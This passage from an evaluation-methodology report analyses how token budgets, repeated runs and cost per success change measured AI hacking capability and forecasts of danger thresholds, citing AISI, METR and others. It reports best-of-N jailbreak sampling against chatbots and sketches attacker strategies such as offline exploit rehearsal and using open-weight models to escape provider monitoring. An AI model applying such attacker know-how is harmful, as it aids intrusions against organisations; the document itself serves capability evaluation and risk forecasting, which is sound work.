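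The curve can never fall under this definition, because a successful run counts as a success at every larger budget. That suits hacking, since an attacker who finds the right password at 8 million tokens still has it at 40 million, but it suits medical advice less well. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also scored each run by its first or last answer instead of its best. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

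To judge whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log10(2), about 0.30, gives g_cap, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as having reached a plateau if g_cap is below one percentage point. In AISI's 5%-to-30% illustration, g_cap would be about 18 percentage points.

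On the capture-the-flag tasks, the performance of all ten models AISI had tested was still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the performance of three of the five models was still rising at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low level, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview at a high level.

The one-point rule is easy to meet with small samples, because one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 355 capture-the-flag runs per model, a curve counts as rising if just two runs succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, with five runs of 32 steps each, one additional step in one run is enough. A curve described as "still rising" can therefore be climbing steeply or reflect only a couple of late successes, and a reader needs the value of g_cap to know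 which.

The plateau for Mythos Preview seems to conflict with AISI's own posts. In April AISI wrote that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably continue to do so beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint, which may account for some of the difference. Yet in May, when it had results from that checkpoint, AISI still expected recent models to gain from more than 100 million tokens. Part of the explanation may be that a run cannot score any higher once it has completed all 32 steps. A model that finishes the range in most of its runs will then seem to stop benefiting from a larger budget, even if it would benefit on a harder range.

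### Where a larger budget bought little

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much success rose on each non-cyber benchmark when they raised the budget from the usual published limit to their own cap. The budget increases differ widely, so the last column of this table divides each gain by the number of budget doublings.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | New cap | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
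|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's gain per doubling of the budget is close to FrontierMath's. Its total gain was only 1.3 points because the budget rose by little more than a third. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve FrontierMath problems and the gains varied widely between models.

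Performance on SWE-Bench Pro is flat between 16 million and 30 million tokens but rises at smaller budgets. In a later post, AISI reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. SWE-Bench Pro's usual upper limit is high enough that most of the gain occurs below it. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

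The way the runs ended helps explain the flat curves. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended before using its 10 million tokens, because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer and the scaffold stopped it. The same thing ended 92% of the runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, but about a third of such runs on TerminalBench used the whole budget. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that these models, in this scaffold, ran out of different things to try. It doesn't show that 10 million tokens of medical reasoning are useless, because no model did that much reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues accordingly don't rule out larger gains with another scaffold.

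On HealthBench, letting models revise their answers raised performance by about 14 points, but 90% of that gain came within three submissions, which take few tokens.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which studies agents that train other AI models, describes a similar limit. When the agents trained a model for easier tests of arithmetic and programming, its scores rose steadily as they used more tokens, with each point taking an average of 0.9 million to 3.7 million tokens. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which may have been chance. According to the paper, this is because extra tokens let an agent refine its initial strategy but don't lead it to a better one.

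This is a reason to doubt that budget can substitute for ability, and it probably applies to some attacks too. If an exploit depends on an idea the model never generates, longer runs won't produce the exploit. But a tester who sees a flat curve can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the scaffold is poor, and AISI's cyber results show that success often levels off at a larger budget than testers had assumed.

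Even when agents keep improving, they don't seem to do better than the logarithmic pattern for long. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them improved throughout, but in the later part of that range each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain than the one before. (The gains are in Elo ratings, which compare solutions head to head as in chess, so they don't convert directly into success rates.)

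### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model can have a higher curve than an older one because it solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. *Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve one of those tasks.

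On the capture-the-flag tasks, reach, reliability and token efficiency all improved between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Using a regression, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that reach rose by about 49 percentage points over that year for a task of average difficulty. Reliability rose by about 22 points, and both gains were larger on harder tasks. The newest models also needed only about a quarter as many output tokens per solved task as the oldest. Part of this difference could arise because newer models solve some tasks that older ones can't. But on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest still used only about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

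The other benchmarks showed less of this saving, and McFadyen and colleagues found no clear efficiency gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. They conclude that progress has come mostly from greater reach and reliability. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection, which the averages don't show.

Better efficiency moves a capability curve to the left, so a small budget achieves what used to take a large one. Better reliability raises the curve wherever the model already succeeded some of the time. New reach tends to raise the right-hand end, because the newly solvable tasks are mostly hard ones that take many tokens. A test budget that showed most of what one model could do may therefore miss more of what its successor can do, even though the successor is more efficient.

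Curves may also be getting steeper, but this is less certain. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models clearly had steeper curves, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and steepness (1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one). But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although it does report that curves have moved upward and that the largest useful budget has grown. McFadyen and colleagues' results are consistent with both findings, because steepening seems to depend on the type of task. Steepness rose with release date for cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but was almost unrelated to it on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam.

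### Why more tokens help

One reason is that a longer run gives an agent time to recover from mistakes. If a command fails or a password doesn't work, the agent can try something else. Before late 2025, many models lost track of the task too early to benefit much from the extra time.

The Last Ones had no defenders, so a hundred failed attempts used up only tokens, but an alert security team might end the attack after the tenth. Success rates measured on an undefended range could therefore keep rising with budget for longer than they would against defenders who respond.

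Recovery also requires the agent to detect its mistakes. AISI suggests that gains are largest where agents can check their own work, as in programming, mathematics and hacking, and weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of the five non-cyber benchmarks with and without feedback, which tests part of this claim. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three, feedback had no clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

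In the cyber tests, the model always got feedback from the scaffold on whether it had completed the task. This is less artificial than it would be in medicine, because a hacker can usually tell anyway, for example by seeing whether a stolen password opens the account or an exploit gives control of a program.

Longer tasks also need more tokens to complete. AISI compared how long a task would take a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The relationship is a power law:

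tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^a

Here c is a constant, and the exponent a lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. The pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, which suggests that agents need these tokens and aren't simply wasting them. However, individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

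A power law of this kind can produce the steady gain per doubling. For example, a collection might have ten tasks that take an expert one hour, ten that take two, ten that take four and ten that take eight. If an agent needs 1.5 million tokens for each hour of human work, it can finish ten tasks with a budget of 1.5 million tokens per task, twenty with 3 million, thirty with 6 million and all forty with 12 million. Each doubling adds ten tasks, so the curve is a straight line when the budget is on a logarithmic scale.

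The line is straight only because the collection has the same number of tasks at each length. If 35 of the 40 tasks took one hour, the same agent's curve would rise early and then stay almost flat. The gain per doubling depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model, so AISI's figure can't be assumed to hold for real attacks, whose mix of lengths may be quite different.

The figure of 1.5 million tokens an hour comes from The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates at 20 hours and that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. The older estimate of 14 hours would raise the figure to about 2.1 million. The choice of estimate has fairly little effect on a test budget, because under the power law a 20-hour task needs at most 1.4 times as many tokens as a 14-hour one.

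AISI's rule of thumb, that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions, is harder to reconcile with its exponent. Even with an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times. At the rate of The Last Ones, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens. However, AISI cites a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. AISI published the exponent before the paper behind it, so it is best to treat both the exponent and the round numbers as provisional.

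There is much stronger evidence that success rises with a larger token budget than there is for exactly how much it rises. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a complete attack on an organisation.

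## When does a low success rate still matter?

An attacker can spend a larger budget on more runs instead of longer ones. If a run costs a few dollars and a failure has no other consequences, even a model that succeeds 5% of the time is a usable tool. A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker can't try again or if trying again wouldn't help.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in any one run, and the result of one run has no effect on the next. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

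P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a probability p = 5% of success, the chance of at least one success is about 51% after 14 runs and 90% after 45. At p = 1%, reaching roughly the same chances takes 69 and 230 runs. These figures assume that runs are independent, which is fair in a test because each run starts from a fresh copy of the task and no memory carries over from earlier runs. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is usually easy in hacking.

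A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Putting the measured success rate straight into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. If p is 50%, the true chance of at least one success in two runs is 75%. A tester who makes two runs will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%.

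Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, restate an estimator without this bias, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for models that write code. From n runs with c successes, it is:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. If one of ten runs succeeded and k is 5, 126 of the 252 possible sets contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 50%. The simpler formula gives 41% for a success rate of 10%.

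The estimator only works if k, the number of attempts, is no larger than n, the number of runs per task. AISI's capture-the-flag data has five runs per task, so it can't directly show what would happen after 45 attempts.

### Why an average can mislead

The formula applies to one task with one value of p, but published success rates are usually averages over many tasks. Here are three collections of tasks, each with an average success rate of 5%:

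| Collection | 1 run per task | 14 runs | 45 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 51% | 90% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| One task in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last collection, the agent solves one task every time and can't solve the other nineteen at all, so retries add nothing. Applying the formula to the average success rate would badly overstate the danger, since it predicts that the agent will solve 90% of the tasks within 45 runs.

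A tester can tell these cases apart only by looking at each task separately. Even then, rules that filter out lucky successes, such as the two-success rule that McFadyen and colleagues use for reach, can hide tasks that an attacker could solve by trying repeatedly. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, five runs will produce fewer than two successes 92% of the time, but an attacker would have a better than even chance of solving the task within seven runs. The rule makes sense for comparing generations of models but is unsuitable for ruling out a danger.

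### Predicting many attempts from a few

Feng and colleagues tried to predict the effect of many retries when the chance of success varies from item to item. Their items were 159 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, which they tried to make chatbots answer. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then tried to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts from a sample of only 100.

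Predictions made by putting each request's measured rate into the formula missed the true share by 12 percentage points on average. A request that never succeeded in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it never will, even if its true rate is one in 500. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for probabilities. This reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

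They also turned the prediction around to define *Budget@τ*, the number of attempts per request needed to succeed on a share τ of the requests. If S_n is the share that succeed within n attempts, then:

Budget@τ ≈ n × ((1 − S_n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

A small α, which comes from the fitted distribution, means that many requests have a very low chance of success, so the overall success rate rises slowly with more attempts. (The paper's explanation has this backwards, but its formula is right.) If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, which is within the range that Feng and colleagues found, reaching 90% takes about 1,600 attempts. It would take only about 250 if every request had the same chance of success.

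Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a 95% success rate. In three cases where they knew the true number, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for an attacker who retries.

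Feng and colleagues didn't test Budget@τ on cyber tasks, and it may be unreliable there. The beta distribution gives every item some chance of success, so it predicts that enough attempts will solve everything, but a model may never be able to solve some cyber tasks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of items can never be solved, so success levels off below 100%. But a tester who has seen only failures on a task can't easily tell whether the model's success rate is zero or one in a thousand.

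Repeated runs need not be expensive. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, ten runs on each of its 71 tasks would cost about $7,100, compared with $142,000 for 200 runs on each. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that ten attempts per item can be enough if there are many items. They had hundreds or thousands of items in mind, though, so 71 tasks would give a rougher estimate.

### One long run or several short ones

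An attacker with a fixed budget has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on their five non-cyber benchmarks by dividing the same total budget among one, two, five or ten runs and counting a success if any run succeeded. This table shows the results at the largest budget they tested, and roughly how large the total budget had to be before ten runs did better than one.

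| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs helped a lot on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to write an answer and a fresh start can produce a different one. The other three benchmarks require work on a computer, so a run needs enough tokens to make progress before repeating it is useful. On these benchmarks, splitting the budget across runs helped only near the top of the tested range.

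The HealthBench comparison is less even than it looks, because the scaffold stopped nearly all the long runs early. The ten short runs each had a fresh start, but they probably also did more work in total. The result also depends on someone being able to pick out the good answer from the ten.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. If this trend continues, testers who use many short runs will underestimate the capabilities of the newest models most.

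This comparison included no cyber benchmark. Hacking has more in common with the computer tasks, and The Last Ones shows that short runs can fail however often an attacker repeats them. But whether repetition helps depends on the tasks. In AISI's illustration, 2 million tokens give a 5% success rate and 50 million give 30%, so an attacker with 50 million tokens could make one long run or 25 short ones. If every task has a 5% chance of being solved in a short run, 25 runs at a task have a 72% chance of at least one success. If the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, the attacker still solves only 5% of the tasks after 25 runs. The capability curve looks the same in both cases, so testers need results for individual tasks to know whether one long run or many short ones would be more dangerous.

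### What a success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. This is the same as the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
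|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford the costs, even though the success rates look negligible. Irregular concludes that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved. That's reasonable for the challenge itself, where the attacker can restart the test environment at will.

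The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker will spend more. Someone who spends $224, the expected cost of the cryptography challenge, still has about a 36% chance of failing to solve it. A 90% chance of success would cost about $510, or 2.3 times the expected cost, and that ratio is about the same for any low success rate.

The result of a single run can also change these estimates a lot. Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but one success in 24 would give the 4.16% rate. In that case, one more success would have lowered the estimated cost to about $480, and one fewer would have left no estimate. When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 of tokens is much more informative than a failure after $2.

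The cost per success also varies between attackers and over time. A skilled group with a better scaffold than the tester's may pay less, while a novice who can't reproduce the tester's set-up may pay more. Prices for the same model tend to fall, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs.

In the network challenge, an attacker could also save money by abandoning long runs early. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit of 1,000 turns. If every success cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, a quarter of Irregular's figure.

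AISI calculated the cost per success at different token budgets on difficult challenges. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows and the agent has time to finish. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it can't solve.

The illustration with 5% and 30% success produces the same shape. Suppose that tokens cost 20 cents per million, which makes a full 50-million-token run cost $10, and that every run uses its whole budget:

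| Token budget | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | $0.30 | 2.8% | $11 |
| 3 million | $0.60 | 8.1% | $7 |
| 8 million | $1.60 | 15.8% | $10 |
| 20 million | $4.00 | 22.9% | $17 |
| 50 million | $10.00 | 30.0% | $33 |

AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to measure a model's capability without overspending. This works well for estimating what an attack would cost, but poorly for finding the most that a model can do. In the example, the cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%. A tester who stopped there would miss every task that needs a longer run. Those tasks might still be well within an attacker's means, since even the $33 at the bottom of the table is trivial for a criminal group.

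At AISI's average of $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, a 5% success rate means $200 per success. At the same success rate, Irregular's most expensive runs, which cost nearly $100 each, would bring that to nearly $2,000.

### Extra spending on attack and on defence

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested whether extra money helps attackers and defenders equally. They used the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench for attack and BOTS v1, a public exercise, for defence. In BOTS v1, an investigator searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 scored questions about two intrusions, and loses points for hints after wrong answers. They ran each task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per run, then used the same runs to work out what the score would have been with a limit of $0.80.

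| Model | Gain on attack tasks above $0.80 | Gain on defence tasks above $0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | not measurable | 4.0 |

Extra money helped attack more than defence for two of the four models. It helped GPT-5.5 more on defence, because the model solved most of the attack tasks for less than $0.80 and had little left to gain. DeepSeek v4 Pro's attack runs were capped at $0.75, so the effect of a larger attack budget is unknown.

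Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents spent the money. The agents explored further and recovered from false starts on attack tasks, but on defence tasks they often made more searches after they had already missed the crucial evidence. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the defence tasks to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point.

Two features of the defence exercise could also account for much of the result. Opus 4.8 already had 91% of the points at $0.80, so it couldn't have gained another 18.8 percentage points. The exercise has been public since 2017, and given only the questions, without the logs or any other tools, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still earned 50% and 55% of the points. This suggests that some of the answers were in their training data, and a model doesn't need a larger budget to recall an answer. The study is therefore decent evidence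 that a larger budget improves success on some attack tasks, but weak evidence that defenders benefit less.

DeepSeek v4 Flash's attack runs are a real example of rising cost per success. They cost about 34 cents per success with the lower limit and about 48 cents with the higher one. (Kassianik and colleagues' own figures are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three runs per task by the average number of tasks solved in one run.) Each additional success with the higher limit cost about $1.50, which is more than four times the 34-cent average but still very little.

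A low score in the study sometimes reflected refusals instead of a lack of ability. In one set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and solved 9.4% of the attack tasks. In a later set, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, it solved 87.2%. Other things may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

### Do failed attempts give the attacker away?

The main objection to this arithmetic is that real targets differ from test environments. A failed attack may set off an alarm, and the defenders can then block the attacker or fix the flaw. Irregular accepts this objection for skilled groups, often working for a state, that target one particular system. For them, the chance of succeeding within a few attempts may matter more than the cost.

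A small change to the formula shows how strong the objection is. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads the defenders to shut the attacker out for good. The attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, and the chance of eventual success is:

P(success before being shut out) = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%) and failures are never detected, the attacker eventually succeeds. If one failure in twenty gets the attacker shut out (d = 5%), the chance of eventual success is 51%. It falls to 21% if d is one in five, and to just under 10% if d is one in two. Even moderately good detection therefore removes most of the benefit of retrying against a single target. AISI's ranges are undefended, so tests on them can't be used to estimate d.

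Irregular replies that many criminals don't care which target they hit, so they can attack many organisations and accept that most attempts will fail. Attacks are hard to trace, and defenders have to pick out real threats from a lot of harmless activity.

This reply also addresses the problem with averages. Suppose an agent can always break into one organisation in twenty and never into the others. Retrying against an organisation it can't break into is useless, but an attacker who tries 45 randomly chosen organisations once each has a 90% chance of breaking into at least one. Detection by the others comes too late to help the victim.

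Spreading attacks across many organisations does not always make up for a low success rate. If many of the organisations use the same security company, an alert at one could protect the rest, so the attempts are not independent. Spreading attacks also mostly finds weakly defended targets, so it makes a low success rate worrying for ransomware against ordinary businesses but is much less help to someone who wants to get into a particular power station.

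Such an attacker might instead rehearse offline. Anyone who can get a copy of the target's software can run an agent against it thousands of times without touching the target, and wait to attack until an exploit works. Suppose an agent writes a working exploit in 5% of runs, and the rest of the attack then has a 20% chance of succeeding against the live target. One attempt at the whole attack has a 1% chance of success without rehearsal, and an 18% chance after 45 rehearsals of the exploit.

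Attackers can rehearse only against systems they can copy. Browsers and operating systems are easy to obtain, so a low success rate at writing exploits for them is little reassurance, however well the target's defenders watch their network. A company's network layout, passwords and alarms are much harder to reproduce, so for steps that depend on them, the success rate on the first few attempts matters most.

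An attacker who rehearses on a commercial model can still be detected, because the company that runs it can look for accounts that make hundreds of attempts to write exploits. Running an open-weight model on private hardware avoids that check. In 117 runs on Kassianik and colleagues' attack tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused and succeeded 86% of the time.

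## Does the budget change how fast a threshold seems to approach?

A larger test budget makes today's best models look more capable and makes progress from one model to the next look faster. Both effects shorten the time that seems to remain before a model reaches a danger threshold. On AISI's cyber tasks, a hypothetical threshold looks about a year away with a small budget and about two months away with a large one.

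Forecasts like these use the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% and 80% horizons of leading models on software tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed about 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

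### Fitting the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at METR. Testers first need to know how long each task takes people. METR typically has about four engineers attempt a task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR lacks usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for each of those. AISI has timed experts on a little over a third of its cyber tasks and uses estimates for the rest.

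The testers then run the model several times on every task (about eight times in METR's case, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*) and fit a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate q is the length at which the curve crosses q:

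t_q = 2^((α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β)

Suppose doubling a task's length halves a model's odds of success, and the model has even odds on one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then one hour. Its odds are 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% success rate, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that it holds fairly well overall but fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

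They also found that repeated runs add less information than they seem to. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A tester who wants a more precise horizon needs more tasks, because extra runs on the old ones help little.

### What a token cap does to the fit

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap makes a model fail long tasks it could otherwise finish, but doesn't affect short ones. Suppose that a model has an 80% horizon of four hours when it has all the tokens it needs, and that each doubling of task length halves the model's odds of success. Suppose also that every task takes 1.5 million tokens per hour of human time, the rate from The Last Ones. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model can't finish any task longer than an hour and 40 minutes.

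| Human time | Success with enough tokens | Success with 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0% |

If the tester makes the same number of runs at each length and fits an ordinary logistic curve to the last column, the 80% horizon comes out at about one hour instead of four. The 50% horizon comes out at about 1.3 hours instead of 16. (In practice the cut-off is more gradual, because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how many tokens they need. Mythos Preview finished some tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million.)

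AISI describes its method as "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". This probably means that it counted a run as a success at a given budget only if the run succeeded within that many tokens, and then fitted a separate curve for each budget. The penalty discourages extreme values of α and β, which an ordinary fit can produce when a model solves nearly everything. The fit estimates what the model can do at each budget and doesn't correct for the cap. Comparing the budgets shows how much the smaller cap hides.

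In statistics, censoring often means treating the outcome of an unfinished run as unknown. A tester could treat runs that hit the token cap this way, because they might have succeeded later, but the estimated success rate could easily be too high. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports an international testing exercise, found that one model had reached the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget barely raised its success rate. The model seems to have been using up tokens without making progress. However, that exercise considered budgets of around 5 million tokens, and later models tested by AISI gained a good deal beyond 10 million.

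Cutting long runs short after the fact also isn't quite the same as testing with a small budget. METR points out in a July 2026 note on measures of ability that someone who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week, and that it's unclear how much this matters for agents. If agents would use tokens more efficiently when told that they had only 2.5 million, the low-budget horizons from AISI's fit are too short, and the gap in horizons between budgets is smaller than it looks.

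### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. The next month, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same rate for progress in some areas. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. The revised figure covers the 80% horizon since late 2024, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. A tenfold increase would take 27 months at the eight-month rate and 16 months at the 4.7-month rate.

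The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any one gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated one of 4.2 months from METR's software results. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend, and in May AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

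In July AISI estimated horizons at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the best current models, it raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

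The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the corresponding doubling times as 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. The ratio between these ranges is slightly larger than the 60% figure implies, but the numbers are too rough for the difference to matter.

Even the slower of these rates is much faster than doubling every 4.7 months (about 143 days), though both use the same token cap. The difference must come mostly from the models and the period that AISI included, since the July trend covers only the past year. So the choice of period changed the doubling time about as much as the twentyfold increase in budget did, and comparisons between published doubling times need to account for both the period and the budget.

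The two July trends also can't extend very far into the past. Traced backward from the current horizons of 2 and 14 hours, they meet roughly ten months to a year earlier, which would mean the larger budget made no difference at that point. This can't be exactly right, because AISI found that older models also gained something from extra tokens, but it roughly fits AISI's observation that budgets rarely changed results before late 2025.

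### How far away is a 40-hour threshold?

Suppose a government decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. (No developer or government has adopted this threshold.) The warning time is the number of doublings that remain, log2(40 / current horizon), multiplied by the doubling time.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 2 hours | 14 hours |
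| Doublings to 40 hours | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Doubling time | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |
| Warning time | 290–393 days | 61–76 days |

A developer that needs six months to prepare stronger safeguards would have plenty of time under the first estimate but far too little under the second. A planner who combined the 2-hour horizon with February's doubling time of 4.7 months would expect the threshold to be 20 months away.

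Most of the lost time comes from the higher starting point. With a current horizon of 14 hours but the slower doubling time, the threshold would be 102 to 138 days away, so the starting point alone removes about six to eight months. The faster doubling removes another six to nine weeks. A tester can improve the estimate of the starting point by running today's models with more tokens, but a trend fitted to a year of releases will stay uncertain for some time.

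The large-budget estimate is better for judging what attackers could do, since they can easily afford the extra tokens. It is still sensitive to small errors. If the true horizon at 50 million tokens were 10 hours, the threshold would be 80 to 100 days away, but if it were 20 hours, the threshold would be only 40 to 50 days away.

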